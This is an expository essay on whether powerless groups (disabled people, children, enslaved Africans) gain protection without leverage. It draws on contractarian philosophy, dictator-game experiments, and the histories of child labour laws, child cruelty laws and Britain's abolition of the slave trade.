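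In *Disability and the Social Contract* (2007), the disability scholars Silvers and Stein admired Nussbaum's aims but worried about her minimum levels of capability. If only people who come close to these levels can live a "fully human life", those who cannot reach them may be stigmatised. Nussbaum also says little about what to do when money is short. A state that moves some disabled people from institutions into ordinary housing may have less left for those who stay behind. Nussbaum treats every capability as essential, so she doesn't say whose claim should come first. This is a serious gap for groups without leverage, who can't put pressure on officials when they have to decide which claims to postpone.

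### Trust instead of bargaining

Others have tried to include powerless people while keeping the idea of a contract. Many disabled people already contribute, or could if workplaces accommodated them, so mutual advantage is a reason to include them. The difficult cases are people whose care will always take more from others than they can give back. *Justice through Trust* (Silvers and Francis, 2005) argued that philosophers created this problem by modelling the contract on a bargain between similar parties, and proposed treating the contract as a way of building trust instead.

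Silvers and Francis start from the fact that no society can enforce every agreement. Cooperation is easier and more stable when people expect others to treat them well without being forced to. A disabled woman who relies on a carer cannot bargain with him as an equal, but she can trust him and be trusted in turn. When their relationship goes well, it adds to a general climate of trust that benefits everyone. She therefore contributes to society even if she never returns the carer's help. Silvers and Francis also thought that people have less reason to trust a society's institutions if anyone might become an outsider.

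This makes dependence look less one-sided than Gauthier's theory does. But the benefit may be small, and a society could preserve trust among its stronger members while neglecting a few people they rarely meet. *The Disabled Contract*, a book on severe intellectual disability and the social contract, calls Silvers and Francis's essay the best contractarian argument for including people with such disabilities. *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, a summary of the book, still concludes that recent attempts to include them either fail to give them a robust moral status or make that status derivative and contingent.

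Someone with bargaining power can also use it for someone without any. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bob refuses to make an agreement with Jane unless she accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko. If she agrees, she owes it to Rosko himself not to hurt him, although he has offered her nothing. *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (Cohen, 2016) argues more generally that contractarianism can require decent treatment for many animals and is more inclusive than even Gauthier sometimes suggested. But Rosko is protected only because Bob cares about him. A stray dog would have no such protection, and Bob might give way if Jane offered him enough.

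Campaigns for powerless groups often work like Bob's bargain. The campaigners use their own votes or money to get concessions for the group. This leverage protects the group, but only for as long as the campaigners' conviction lasts.

### What is owed and what people give

Hume held that people owe no justice to creatures who cannot resist, and that only their masters' "compassion and kindness" would restrain the masters. Buchanan and Nussbaum dispute the first claim. If they are right, powerless people have a right to protection, but they may not get it. Even if Gauthier's theory of duty were correct, people might still protect the powerless out of sympathy, as many parents protect children who will never repay them.

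Widely held beliefs about duty can fail to change behaviour. Buchanan and Powell give the example that many people now say the living owe justice to future generations, but governments have let climate change become very hard to solve. They suspect that much of this talk expresses a wish to appear enlightened rather than a real change of mind.

Still, whether people regard help as charity or justice can greatly affect what the group receives. A duty of charity lets donors choose whom to help and how much to give, whereas a duty of justice is owed to a particular person and the state can enforce it. Buchanan and Powell explain why charity often falls short even among well-meaning people. Donors may all help the same patients and overlook others. A hospital may need more money than any one donor can give, and donors may hold back because they doubt that others will contribute. Some will intend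 to give more later but never do. A legal right to health care, paid for by taxes, can solve these problems even if people become no more compassionate.

### Giving to people who cannot refuse

Economists have measured what people give to someone with no power, in experiments much simpler than any real society. In the ultimatum game, one person receives a sum of money, perhaps 10 dollars, and proposes how to split it with a stranger. The stranger can accept the split or refuse it, in which case neither gets anything. The dictator game is the same except that the stranger cannot refuse.

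In *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (2004), Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 percent of the money on average, and recipients rejected 16 percent of the offers. Engel's *Dictator Games* (2011) combined the results of more than a hundred experiments in which recipients had no power to reject what they were given. Dictators gave 28 percent on average. About 36 percent of them gave nothing, 17 percent gave half and 5 percent gave everything.

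The two averages come from different experiments with different participants, so they don't establish that the power to refuse is worth 12 percent of the money and that the other 28 percent comes from concern for the recipient. When Forsythe, Horowitz, Savin and Sefton (1994) ran both games under the same conditions, offers averaged a little under half of the money in the ultimatum game and a little under a quarter in the dictator game. In that comparison, removing the recipient's power to refuse reduced the average offer by about half.

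A veto is also less useful if using it hurts too much. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) ran ultimatum games in villages in north-east India, with stakes of up to about 1,600 hours' wages, and encouraged proposers to make low offers. At the highest stakes, only one of 24 recipients refused. The rules let recipients punish an unfair proposer, but few could afford to do so. Strikers without savings face the same difficulty.

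The 28 percent is not a reliable measure of concern either, because small changes to the dictator game can eliminate most of the giving. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002) had some dictators earn their money by answering exam questions. In a further version, even the experimenters could not tell who had given what. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave both players 5 dollars and the dictator 5 more. Some dictators could only give money, while others could also take some of the recipient's.

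| Experiment | Dictator's situation | Dictators who gave something |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry and colleagues | Received 10 dollars as a gift | 81% |
| Cherry and colleagues | Earned the 10 dollars | 21% |
| Cherry and colleagues | Earned the 10 dollars, full anonymity | 5% |
| List | Could only give | 71% |
| List | Could also take 1 dollar | 35% |
| List | Could also take 5 dollars | 10% |

If the dictators in List's basic version had simply wanted the recipient to have more money, the option of taking a dollar should not have stopped them from giving. Many of them probably gave because giving nothing was the meanest thing they could do. Once they could take from the recipient, taking nothing looked decent enough. This suggests that they wanted to avoid behaving badly, which can still be a moral motive, and that what counted as bad behaviour depended on the choices they had.

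List also tried a version in which both players had worked for their money and the dictator could take up to 5 dollars from the other player. Only 6 percent gave anything, but about two-thirds neither gave nor took. Hume would not have expected this restraint towards someone who could not resist. In these experiments, most people respected a powerless stranger's earnings but saw little reason to share their own. However, the recipients were powerless only within the game. The dictators may have been following habits they had learned among people who could complain, retaliate or call the police.

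Later work supports the finding about earned money. A meta-analysis by Umer, Kurosaki and Iwasaki (2022) found that people give more when the money is unearned and when the recipient is a charity. In Oxoby and Spraggon (2008), dictators gave considerably more when the recipients had earned the money being divided. This is encouraging for people whom others regard as having earned a share, but it offers little to those who have never been able to work.

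Some of the giving may also happen because people know they are in an experiment. Winking and Mizer (2013) gave casino chips to people waiting at bus stops in Las Vegas, who could share them with a stranger nearby. Nobody who was unaware of the experiment gave any away.

The sums in most of these studies are too small to show how people would treat the powerless when protection is expensive. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019) found in a meta-analysis that higher stakes hardly changed offers in ultimatum games and slightly reduced giving in dictator games. But even the higher stakes were mostly modest, and each involved a single decision. A pension or a ban on a profitable industry can cost people money every year for decades. Britain's campaign against the slave trade took a much smaller share of national income than the share of the stake that the average player gives away in a dictator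 game, but it was a far greater sacrifice than giving up a few dollars received an hour earlier.

Institutions can also make moral concern more effective than it is in the laboratory. In the dictator game, dictators usually know almost nothing about the recipient, but Engel found that they give more to recipients who seem to deserve it. Campaigners can describe a group's suffering, answer objections and shame people who do nothing. They can ask for a rule that binds everyone. If 100 dictators with 10 dollars each match Engel's averages, they give away about 280 dollars, but 36 of the recipients get nothing. A tax that raised the same amount could give every recipient 2.80 dollars. The dictator game cannot show whether a majority would vote for that tax, because each dictator decides alone.

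## The view that other people's interests protect the powerless, and the case of children

On the third view, powerless people are protected when someone with power benefits from their protection, even if nobody fears or cares about them. For example, voters who would not pay a tax out of sympathy might still support it if they got something back. People outside the group can benefit in at least five ways.

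| Who gains | What they gain | When the gain may end |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives | A better life for someone they love | When the relatives are themselves the danger |
| Rivals of the exploiter | Less competition from cheap labour | When the exploiter goes out of business |
| Politicians | Votes, or a coalition partner's support | When those voters turn to another issue |
| Employers | Healthier or better-trained workers | When they no longer need the workers |
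| People who might one day join the group | Insurance against their own bad luck | When they can insure themselves privately |

Coalition bargaining is one explanation for why Britain ended its slave trade, and relatives have been important in disability politics. Relatives are the hardest of the five to classify. A father who protects his daughter against his own interests acts morally towards her, but he can do so without caring about anyone else's daughter. For the group as a whole, his love works like a private interest, because it gives him a reason to support a general law only when that law helps his own child.

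### What men gained from married women's rights

In the early nineteenth century, a married woman in England or the United States could not own property, sign a contract or keep her earnings. Maine let wives own separate property in 1844, New York followed in 1848, and England passed its first Married Women's Property Act in 1870. British women could not vote for Parliament until 1918, when most of those over 30 gained the right, and American women won the vote nationwide only in 1920. The legislators who passed these property laws, which reduced husbands' power, were therefore men accountable to male voters.

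Doepke and Tertilt (2009), in *Women's Liberation*, asked what those men stood to gain. In their model, a man wants his own wife to have no rights, but he has two reasons to want rights for other men's wives. The first is that his daughters will marry, and he wants them to have some say against their husbands. The second is that he wants his children to marry well-educated people, and the model assumes that mothers care more than fathers about their children's welfare, so children get more schooling where the mother has a say. These gains were too small to matter when education had little economic value. Once new technology raised that value, they outweighed the power a man lost over his own wife, and he would vote for a law that gave rights to all wives, including his own.

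Some of the American evidence fits. The states that acted first were more urban and wealthier, and their girls had more schooling. Paid work by wives explains less, since only 5 percent of married American women were in the labour force as late as 1920. Hazan, Weiss and Zoabi (2016), in *Women's Liberation as a Financial Innovation*, proposed that men gained in a different way. They argued that the old law gave husbands so much control over a wife's money, shares and bonds that women and the parents of daughters avoided holding them, which deprived industry of capital. Cities and industry grew together, so these accounts are hard to tell apart. Doepke and Tertilt concentrate on why men granted rights, and leave the women's movement that demanded them to historians.

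### Who would vote to ban child labour

Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti applied similar reasoning to children in *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (2005). They began by asking who gains from a ban on child labor. Employers lose if their machines or land are more productive with children working them. Adult workers who compete with children for jobs may gain, because their wages rise when the children leave, but only if they do not depend on their own children's earnings.

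An invented mill town with 100 families shows how the vote can go. Each family has one adult in the mill. In 60 families three children work there too, and in the other 40 the children go to school. Each child does a fifth of an adult's work for a fifth of the pay, so the 180 working children do as much as 36 adults. Their competition keeps the adult wage at 10 shillings a week instead of 12.

A ban would raise the income of a family with children at school from 10 shillings to 12. A family with three working children earns 16 shillings, 10 from the adult and 2 from each child, and its income would fall to 12. The ban loses by 60 votes to 40.

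Suppose that a generation later only 30 families send three children to the mill. The 90 child workers do the work of 18 adults, and the adult wage is 11 shillings. A ban would raise the income of each of the other 70 families by one shilling. It would cost each of the 30 families 5.6 shillings, since their income would fall from 17.6 shillings to 12. The ban passes by 70 votes to 30, even if nobody in the town cares more about children than their grandparents did. It passes because more families gain than lose, although the total loss is 168 shillings and the total gain only 70.

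The number of working children depends on how many children parents have and whether they send them to school. Where children earn money, poor parents have reason to have many, and they then oppose a ban on child labour because they depend on the income. Where a ban is in force, parents have fewer children, send them to school, and want the ban to stay. Two countries with the same technology can therefore differ for generations, one with child labour and one without. Doepke and Zilibotti argue that a country with child labour can become one without it when new technology rewards skill, because younger parents then choose to have small families and send their children to school.

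If this is how bans come about, they should arrive when child labour is already in decline, and any effect of the law itself may be hard to detect. The bans should also last, because later families plan their lives around them. In general, protection that depends on a third party's interest should lapse once that party stops benefiting, so the prediction for child labour bans is more hopeful.

The argument also implies that sympathetic foreigners can make child labour harder to end. Doepke and Zilibotti (2009), in *Do International Labor Standards Contribute to the Persistence of the Child Labor Problem?*, found that boycotts and international labour standards tend to reduce support for a ban inside developing countries. A boycott might, for example, push children out of export factories and into family farming. The children would still be working, but they would no longer compete with adult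 workers, who would then have no reason of their own to demand a ban.

### The British Factory Acts

Parliament first tried to regulate the mills in 1802, to protect pauper apprentices, children from workhouses and orphanages who worked for food, clothing and a bed. They made up perhaps a third of the workers in country mills around 1784, according to the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle. An act of 1819 set a minimum age of nine in cotton mills and a maximum working day of twelve hours. Neither law provided paid inspectors to enforce it.

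The Factory Act of 1833 kept children under nine out of most textile mills and limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day. In 1844 Parliament lowered the starting age to eight but cut the younger children's working day to six and a half hours, with three hours of school. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 cut the legal limit for women and older children from twelve hours a day to ten.

Many of the adult mill workers who agitated for these laws wanted a shorter day for themselves and hoped that a mill would have to stop when its children went home. The 1833 act disappointed them, because owners could employ children in relays. But the workers' interest cannot have worked as it does in the invented town, since very few mill workers could vote in 1833. The campaign's best-known leaders, Richard Oastler, Michael Sadler and Lord Ashley, were Tories who did not depend on the mills for a living. They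 could help the children at the manufacturers' expense, so the acts do not meet Kaufmann and Pape's test for costly moral action.

Some manufacturers may have gained too. Nardinelli (1980), in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, estimated that in 1835 children made up about 14 percent of the workforce in steam-powered mills and 21 percent in water-powered ones. A steam-mill owner who did not care about children's welfare could therefore expect a restriction on their labour to hurt his water-powered rivals more than him. Larger firms could also afford to set up a school and organise relays of children. This evidence shows that some manufacturers could gain from restrictions, but not that the prospect of gain influenced any votes.

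Silk had the largest proportion of children in its workforce of any textile industry, yet Parliament exempted it from most of the child labour provisions of the 1833 act. Children in silk mills had as strong a moral claim to protection as children in cotton mills. Nardinelli attributes the exemption to legislators' reluctance to impose restrictions that would seriously harm an industry. Whatever conviction lay behind the act was not strong enough to outweigh the economic harm in the industry where that harm would have been greatest.

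### How much the British laws achieved

Nardinelli relied largely on parliamentary inquiries and the factory inspectors' reports. In the inspectors' returns, the number of children under thirteen in textile factories fell from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838. Their share of the workforce fell from 15.9 to 7.9 percent over the same period, and was 6.8 percent by 1850. The inspectors began enforcing the act only after the 1835 count, so judging by these figures, the act seems to have been effective.

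Nardinelli disagreed, arguing that children's share had been falling for decades before 1833, as machines improved and adult wages rose. It also rose again after 1860, with the acts still in force, and fell once more when schooling became compulsory. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, agreed about the early decline and attributed it to a change in the adult workforce. The first mills had hired children because adults without factory experience made poor factory workers, but a generation later plenty of adults had grown up in the mills.

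You and Tertzakian (2025), in *Child labour and industrialization*, doubt that the fall after 1835 happened. They found age certificates and school attendance records for children at two cotton firms, Quarry Bank in Cheshire and the Strutt mills in Derbyshire, and looked up the same children in the 1851 census, which had missed about a third of their jobs. Parents were more likely to leave out the work of younger siblings, perhaps because they had worked for less time and earned less. After correcting the cotton figures alone, they estimate that 58,000 children under thirteen worked in textiles in 1851. If the census missed the same share in wool, silk and the other branches, the estimate rises to 72,000.

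At the Strutt mills, children's share of the workforce rose from 17.9 percent in 1838 to 22 percent in 1841, then fell to 11.5 percent in 1844. The number of children then held steady until about 1860. At Quarry Bank, improved spinning frames had removed the need for children in some rooms by 1851, but the firm employed them in winding, carding and mule spinning instead.

Two large firms are a narrow basis for conclusions about a whole industry. Their records also do not go back before 1838, so You and Tertzakian cannot test whether child labour was already falling when Parliament acted. Still, both sides think the early acts did little to reduce the number of children at work. Tuttle adds that fines were small compared with what a child's work was worth to the employer or the family.

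The two accounts have different implications for Parliament's motives. If Nardinelli is right, Parliament restricted something that employers were already giving up, which took little conviction. If You and Tertzakian are right, employers in the leading industry of the age still wanted the children, and Parliament imposed at least some cost on them. You and Tertzakian conclude that economic factors alone cannot explain why the state intervened.

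### American state laws

The first restriction in the United States was an 1837 Massachusetts law that required factory children under fifteen to have spent at least three months of the previous year in school. According to the economist Robert Whaples, most laws before 1880 were weak and poorly enforced. By 1900, 24 states had a minimum age for factory work, usually around fourteen in the Northeast and upper Midwest, while most of the South had none. Another 17 states had adopted one by 1910.

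Southern resistance pushed reformers towards a national law, as Schuman (2017) recounts in *History of child labor in the United States*. Congress passed one by a large majority in 1916, but the Supreme Court struck it down two years later, and in 1922 it struck down a tax on firms that employed children. In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment, but too few states ratified it. National limits came only with the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, whose minimum wage also made most children too expensive to hire.

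The fight over the amendment is a useful test because the interests were fairly clear. In *Protection versus the Self-Made Man*, Berger (2026) reports that Southern factory owners largely funded the early opposition, which later attracted conservative women, university leaders and the Catholic archbishop of Boston. Labour unions supported the amendment, which fits Doepke and Zilibotti's account. Women who ran settlement houses in poor districts, such as Jane Addams and Lillian Wald, also supported it, though they did not compete with children for wages.

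In a 1924 referendum, Massachusetts voters rejected the child labour amendment by a wide margin, contrary to what the third view would suggest. The state already had strong labour laws, so its manufacturers and workers would have gained if Congress had imposed similar rules on Southern mills. Opponents had told voters that the amendment would let Washington interfere in family life and stop teenage boys from earning a living. The amendment covered everyone under eighteen, which made this objection easier to believe.

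Over the same period, the share of boys aged 10 to 15 who worked fell from 32.5 percent in 1880 to 26.1 percent in 1900 and 6.4 percent in 1930. *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor* (Moehling 1999) used samples from the 1880, 1900 and 1910 censuses and the triple-differences method to estimate how much of this decline the laws caused.

For example, suppose that in states that adopt a minimum working age of fourteen, the share of thirteen-year-olds at work falls by 8 percentage points. Much of that could be due to rising incomes. Fourteen-year-olds are almost the same age but free to work, and if their share falls by 6 points, the other 2 points might be due to the law. But thirteen-year-olds may have been leaving work faster than fourteen-year-olds everywhere. If their share also falls by 1 point more than that of fourteen-year-olds in states without the law, only 1 of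 the 8 points can be attributed to the law.

Moehling found that the age limits contributed relatively little to the long decline in child labour. Work by thirteen-year-olds fell in states that set the limit at fourteen, but it also fell among thirteen-year-olds who weren't covered by any limit. Whaples suggests that states where child labour was already disappearing may have been more willing to pass laws against it, and that the laws were largely symbolic. This is what one would expect from Doepke and Zilibotti's model.

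Later research with much more data, however, found that child labor laws had large effects. *The Effect of Child Labor Laws on Child Labor*, by Feigenbaum and Russo, used the complete records of every census from 1880 to 1930 except 1890. The laws worked in cities, especially the largest, and had the most effect on children whose parents were immigrants or worked in manufacturing and textiles. They had little effect on whether Black children worked. Another version of the study, *Regulating Child Labor* (2020), also examined compulsory schooling laws and found mixed effects among rural children, both white and Black.

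The second result is probably the better guide to the period as a whole, because samples can miss an effect that a complete count reveals, and the later censuses cover years when enforcement had become more serious. A modern reform also suggests that bans can have some effect of their own. *Child Labor Bans, Employment, and School Attendance* (Kozhaya and Martínez Flores, 2022) found that when Mexico raised its working age from 14 to 15 in 2015, children of the affected age became 1.2 percentage points less likely to work, and their school enrolment rose by 2.2 points.

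The uneven coverage of child labor laws in the United States is equally consistent with self-interest and limited sympathy. Farms employed about two-thirds of working boys in 1900, and farm work was commonly exempt. Adult factory workers had nothing to gain from removing children from cotton fields. But the reformers mostly had white children in mind, and Berger notes that the laws left out occupations in which Black workers were concentrated.

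### Why employers and rulers paid for schools

If Nardinelli is right about the 1880s, compulsory schooling did more than age limits to keep British children out of factories. Schooling was expensive, and the people who paid for it were often richer than those who used it.

The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav argued in *Das Human-Kapital* (2006) that owners of capital supported public education because they profited from it. Early machines needed little skill, but later industry needed workers who could read instructions and do sums, and owners earned more from expensive equipment when such workers ran it. No single firm would pay to educate children who could take a job elsewhere, so employers had a reason to prefer publicly funded schools. As evidence, Galor and Moav found that members of Parliament from counties with more skill-intensive industry were more likely to vote for England's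 Education Act of 1902.

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan attributes the spread of primary schooling to rulers who feared their subjects. In a 2021 study of 109 countries over two centuries, she found that state-controlled primary schooling appeared on average about a century before democracy, and that in three-quarters of the countries that democratised, most children already had access to it. So poor people generally did not need the vote to get primary schools. In a 2022 article, she found that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary education after civil wars. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the central government expanded schooling in the provinces that had rebelled, to teach children to obey.

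If employers promoted schooling because they wanted skilled workers, schools should have spread first where industry needed them and should have taught useful subjects. The theory that rulers wanted order predicts instead that schools spread after unrest, even in farming regions, and concentrated on discipline and loyalty. Paglayan's evidence is stronger for the origins of primary schooling, much of which came before industry needed it. The vote Galor and Moav studied took place in 1902, when English elementary schooling was already compulsory and the question was how to improve and extend it. Both theories could therefore be right about different periods.

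Discipline was also worth money to employers, which makes the two motives harder to separate. You and Tertzakian suggest that mill owners kept employing children partly to train them to follow a timetable and factory routine. These owners' interest in good workers was therefore a reason to keep children at the machines.

Paglayan also describes a different response to the threat of revolt. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich respond to a possible revolt by giving the poor something they want. The Chilean government responded to an actual revolt by trying to make the next generation less likely to rebel. The children did benefit, since most of them learned to read, but the rulers chose what else they learned.

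### Children whom nobody profited from protecting

Laws against cruelty to children in the home are a better test of moral concern than factory laws. Adult workers could earn more when factory laws limited child labour, but their pay did not rise when a neighbour stopped beating a child.

In 1874 Etta Wheeler, a church worker in New York, learned that a foster mother was beating and starving a girl called Mary Ellen. After failing to get help elsewhere, Wheeler turned to Henry Bergh, the founder of the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Bergh's lawyer, Elbridge Gerry, took the case to court. The court removed the girl from the home, and a jury convicted the foster mother. Bergh and Gerry then helped found the New York Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, generally considered the first organisation of its kind. British campaigners founded similar societies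 in Liverpool in 1883 and London in 1884. In 1889 Parliament passed an act that let the police enter a home where they suspected cruelty and let courts take children away from parents convicted of it.

In 1822 Parliament had outlawed cruelty to cattle, even by their owners, 67 years before it gave children similar protection from their parents. The third view does not easily explain this order, because children had relatives who could vote. Children probably waited longer because those relatives were the people the new law would restrain. Many Victorians also thought a father's authority deserved more respect than a drover's.

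Child protection offered its supporters some rewards, including power for prosperous reformers over poor and immigrant families. Berger points out that the New York society concentrated on immigrant child brides, although the daughters of immigrants married young less often than other American girls. But people who wanted to control immigrants had many ways to do it, and these campaigners chose one that required them to investigate the suffering of individual children and raise money to relieve it. Baker seems right that the early advocates had humanitarian motives and that the laws asked for little sacrifice.

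Laws against hitting children go further, because they restrict most of the adults who vote for them. In 1979, Sweden became the first country to ban all corporal punishment of children, including by parents. Its parliament approved the ban by 259 votes to 6. By 2025, more than 65 countries had similar laws. Nobody sells more goods or earns higher wages because of such a ban, and the children it protects can't reward the legislators who passed it.

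These bans spread so widely partly because they required almost nothing of governments. Sweden's law set no new penalty, and the government relied on a publicity campaign that included messages on milk cartons. Governments could also improve their reputation abroad, since the United Nations committee on children's rights presses all member countries to adopt a ban. A ban hardly protects children in countries where officials neither publicize it nor act on complaints. But where officials do, as in Sweden, children have gained protection that neither leverage nor material interest explains well.

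### Whether parents give children leverage

A defender of the leverage view could answer that children have always had power through their parents. Parents vote, strike and riot, and a government that mistreated children would face the parents' opposition.

That power belongs to the parents under the definition of leverage used here, because children cannot decide when to use it. In the chapter *Child Labor*, the philosopher Debra Satz describes the same division in the labour market, where one person chooses the work and another does it. Parents may not know what the work will do to a child's health, or may sacrifice one child for the others. Some abuse their children, and the law then protects those children only if someone other than the parents acts.

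The record on child labour shows how far parents' interests could diverge from their children's. In American families with working children in 1917 to 1919, the children earned 23 percent of the family's income on average. In 1907, more than nine in ten unmarried women under twenty who lived at home and worked in New York's shops and factories gave their parents everything they earned. This was not necessarily greed, since parents had often handed over their own wages when they were young, and many needed the money for food. But their interest in the wages made them unreliable supporters of a ban on child labour.

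If parents' votes protected children, the laws should have worked best for the children of the most powerful parents. Black children fit that pattern, since in much of the South their parents could not vote and the laws did little for the children. But the laws restricted the work of immigrants' children more than that of other children, although many of their parents were not citizens. Reformers seem to have imposed protection on these families, who had little say in it. Pauper apprentices had no parents who could speak for them, yet they were the first factory children to get their own law, though it was weak. The parishes that might have defended them had an interest in sending them away, since each apprentice was one fewer pauper to support.

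Working children had a little leverage inside the family. Whaples reports that a later study by Moehling found families spent more on children's clothing as the children's earnings rose. A successful ban on child labour took away that bargaining power. Most children were surely better off at school, but they had become more dependent on the goodwill of their parents and the state.

Children also differ from other powerless groups because they grow up. Satz notes that today's child will one day decide how much to do for ageing parents, and that uneducated children become adults who cannot demand their rights. A ruler who expects to need soldiers and taxpayers in fifteen years has a reason to look after children now. So children are only a partial test of whether people protect those who will never have power. Cruelty laws provide better evidence than schools, because a state can get useful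 adults without stopping parents from hitting their children.

### The loosening of American laws since 2022

American child labour laws lasted for most of a century after 1938, as Doepke and Zilibotti's model would predict, since families had become smaller and few depended on a child's wages. After the Covid-19 pandemic, employers ran short of workers and teenagers became more valuable to them.

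The Economic Policy Institute's *Child labor laws are under attack in states across the country* (2023) counted ten states where, over two years, legislators had introduced or passed bills to weaken the rules. The institute, a research organisation with close ties to labour unions, called the bills part of a coordinated push. In 2023 Arkansas stopped requiring work permits for children under sixteen, with support from the Foundation for Government Accountability, a conservative think tank. Iowa lengthened the hours that teenagers could work and let them do some previously forbidden jobs in training programmes, after lobbying by restaurant owners and other business groups. In 2024 Florida relaxed its limits on the hours of sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds. Supporters said teenagers and their parents should decide about work without asking the government, much as opponents of the amendment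 had argued in 1924.

Meanwhile, the number of minors whom federal investigators found working illegally had risen by 37 percent in a year. In one case the Labor Department settled in February 2023, a cleaning company had employed 102 children aged thirteen to seventeen in dangerous jobs at meatpacking plants in eight states, many on night shifts. Many of the children in such cases were recent migrants, and some had come without their parents.

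Unions, teachers and children's charities opposed the bills and defeated some of them. In 2024 Wisconsin's governor vetoed a bill to end work permits, and Illinois and Colorado strengthened their laws. In 2025 Florida's legislature considered removing most of the remaining limits on older teenagers' hours, but the session ended without a new law.

The rollback has therefore been real but limited. The federal act of 1938 still sets a minimum that states cannot go below, and the state bills have mostly concerned permits, evening hours and the jobs open to teenagers. No state has tried to let ten-year-olds work in mills again. This may be because the public would find it intolerable, or because employers have little use for ten-year-olds and parents no longer need their wages, so nobody has a strong reason to ask. Both are true, but we cannot tell from the law which of them protects the youngest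 children. Legislators have been willing to reduce protections for fifteen-year-olds, whom employers do have a use for.

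## Whether Britain ended its slave trade out of conviction

Most of the children protected by factory laws had parents in the country, and would grow up to work and pay taxes there. The Africans whom British ships carried across the Atlantic had no relatives in Britain to speak for them, and once on board they had almost no way to put pressure on Parliament. In 1807 Parliament nevertheless banned British subjects from the slave trade and closed the West Indian colonies to new captives. Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slavers. If Britons did this from conviction and at heavy cost to themselves, protection does not always require leverage, but the case is much less informative if the trade had stopped being profitable.

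A country can give up a slave trade without much conviction. Denmark's ban took effect in 1802, five years before Britain's. But Denmark had much less to lose than Britain, because the trade mattered little to the Danish economy and Denmark's forts on the African coast were expensive to maintain. The Danish authorities also expected Britain and France to end their own trades soon and then put pressure on smaller countries.

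### The argument over decline

The historian Eric Williams, later the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain had less to lose by ending its slave trade than people supposed. In his account, profits from slavery had helped finance British industry, but the sugar islands were in decline by the time the abolitionists began to campaign. He argued that industrialists who wanted free trade had no reason to keep protecting the planters, and that ending first the slave trade and then slavery helped industrial capitalism advance.

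Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain ended its slave trade when the trade was close to its height. The figures that Kaufmann and Pape collected support him. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805 and 1806. Both shares were rising. The West Indies accounted for 21 percent of Britain's overseas trade between 1803 and 1807, more than at any other time.

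Events after the ban also count against Williams. Over the next 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Planters in Cuba and Brazil probably would not have expanded so fast if sugar grown by slaves had poor commercial prospects. Britain's share of world sugar production fell to 15 percent by 1850, although some of that fall followed the emancipation of the colonies' slaves in the 1830s rather than the 1807 ban.

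A planter who grows a record crop can still lose money if the price falls, so planters may still have been in difficulty in 1807. But these output figures make it unlikely that the system was already dying, and in 1999 Kaufmann and Pape described the decline thesis as discredited.

### What scholars still defend in Williams

Williams's other main claim, that slavery helped Britain to industrialise, has fared better. The University of Warwick's *The Story of Britain's Industrial Revolution* (2024) summarises an economic study which estimated that slavery investment raised total income by more than 40 percent in the regions most involved in it. The study estimated that capitalists' incomes there more than doubled, while landlords' incomes fell by about 7 percent. Derenoncourt's *Atlantic Slavery's Impact on European and British Economic Development* (2025) found that a 10 percent increase in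 slaving voyages was associated with a 1.1 percent increase in the population of European port cities between 1600 and 1850. But according to the advocacy site History Reclaimed, the historian David Eltis argued in *Atlantic Cataclysm* (2025) that slavery had only a limited effect on the British economy, which would have industrialised without it.

Whoever is right, this part of Williams's argument does little to show that self-interest explains abolition. If slavery was still enriching British investors and ports in 1807, Parliament gave up more by attacking it than if it had become unprofitable.

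Some historians still offer economic explanations for abolition. Among the historians who answered in History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026), James Walvin pointed to economic factors and Gelien Matthews to the revolutionary conduct of enslaved people. Mullen's *Henry Dundas* (2021) lists the decline of the West Indian economy and the belief that free labour was superior among the forces that historians think made abolition convenient. But the belief in free labour was a prediction about profits, and it proved wrong, since free-grown sugar cost more than sugar grown by slaves.

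### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort to suppress the slave trade, most from disease. Campaigners for a memorial to the navy's West Africa Squadron, which patrolled the coast for slave ships, count 1,587 dead sailors. The higher figure also includes soldiers in West Africa, members of inland expeditions and officials at Sierra Leone.

The financial estimate, 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, has eight components. The government spent 0.05 percent on naval, diplomatic and legal work against the trade and 0.09 percent on compensation to slave owners, spread over the sixty years. It also lost 0.08 percent in customs revenue, and British consumers paid 0.24 percent in higher sugar prices. British firms gave up or lost 0.55 percent from the slave trade and from supplying the traders, 0.54 percent from lower exports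 to the British West Indies, 0.23 percent from carrying sugar, and 0.17 percent from lower exports to West Africa.

These items add up to 1.95 percent rather than 1.78. The difference is exactly the 0.17 percent for exports to West Africa, and the article does not explain it. One guess is that Kaufmann and Pape left that item out of the total because British goods sold in West Africa were often exchanged for slaves and so already counted as part of the slave trade. The table cites their 1999 work, which is missing from the article's reference list, so readers cannot check how they calculated each item.

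The historian Alan Lester has objected to how supporters of the memorial use the estimate. They claimed that the West Africa Squadron took up 2 percent of the country's economic output, but the only relevant figure in the table is 0.05 percent. Even including compensation, the government spent about 0.14 percent of national income a year, less than the 0.23 percent that rich countries later gave in aid without commercial conditions. Whether Britain made an exceptional sacrifice therefore depends mainly on the private trade it gave up.

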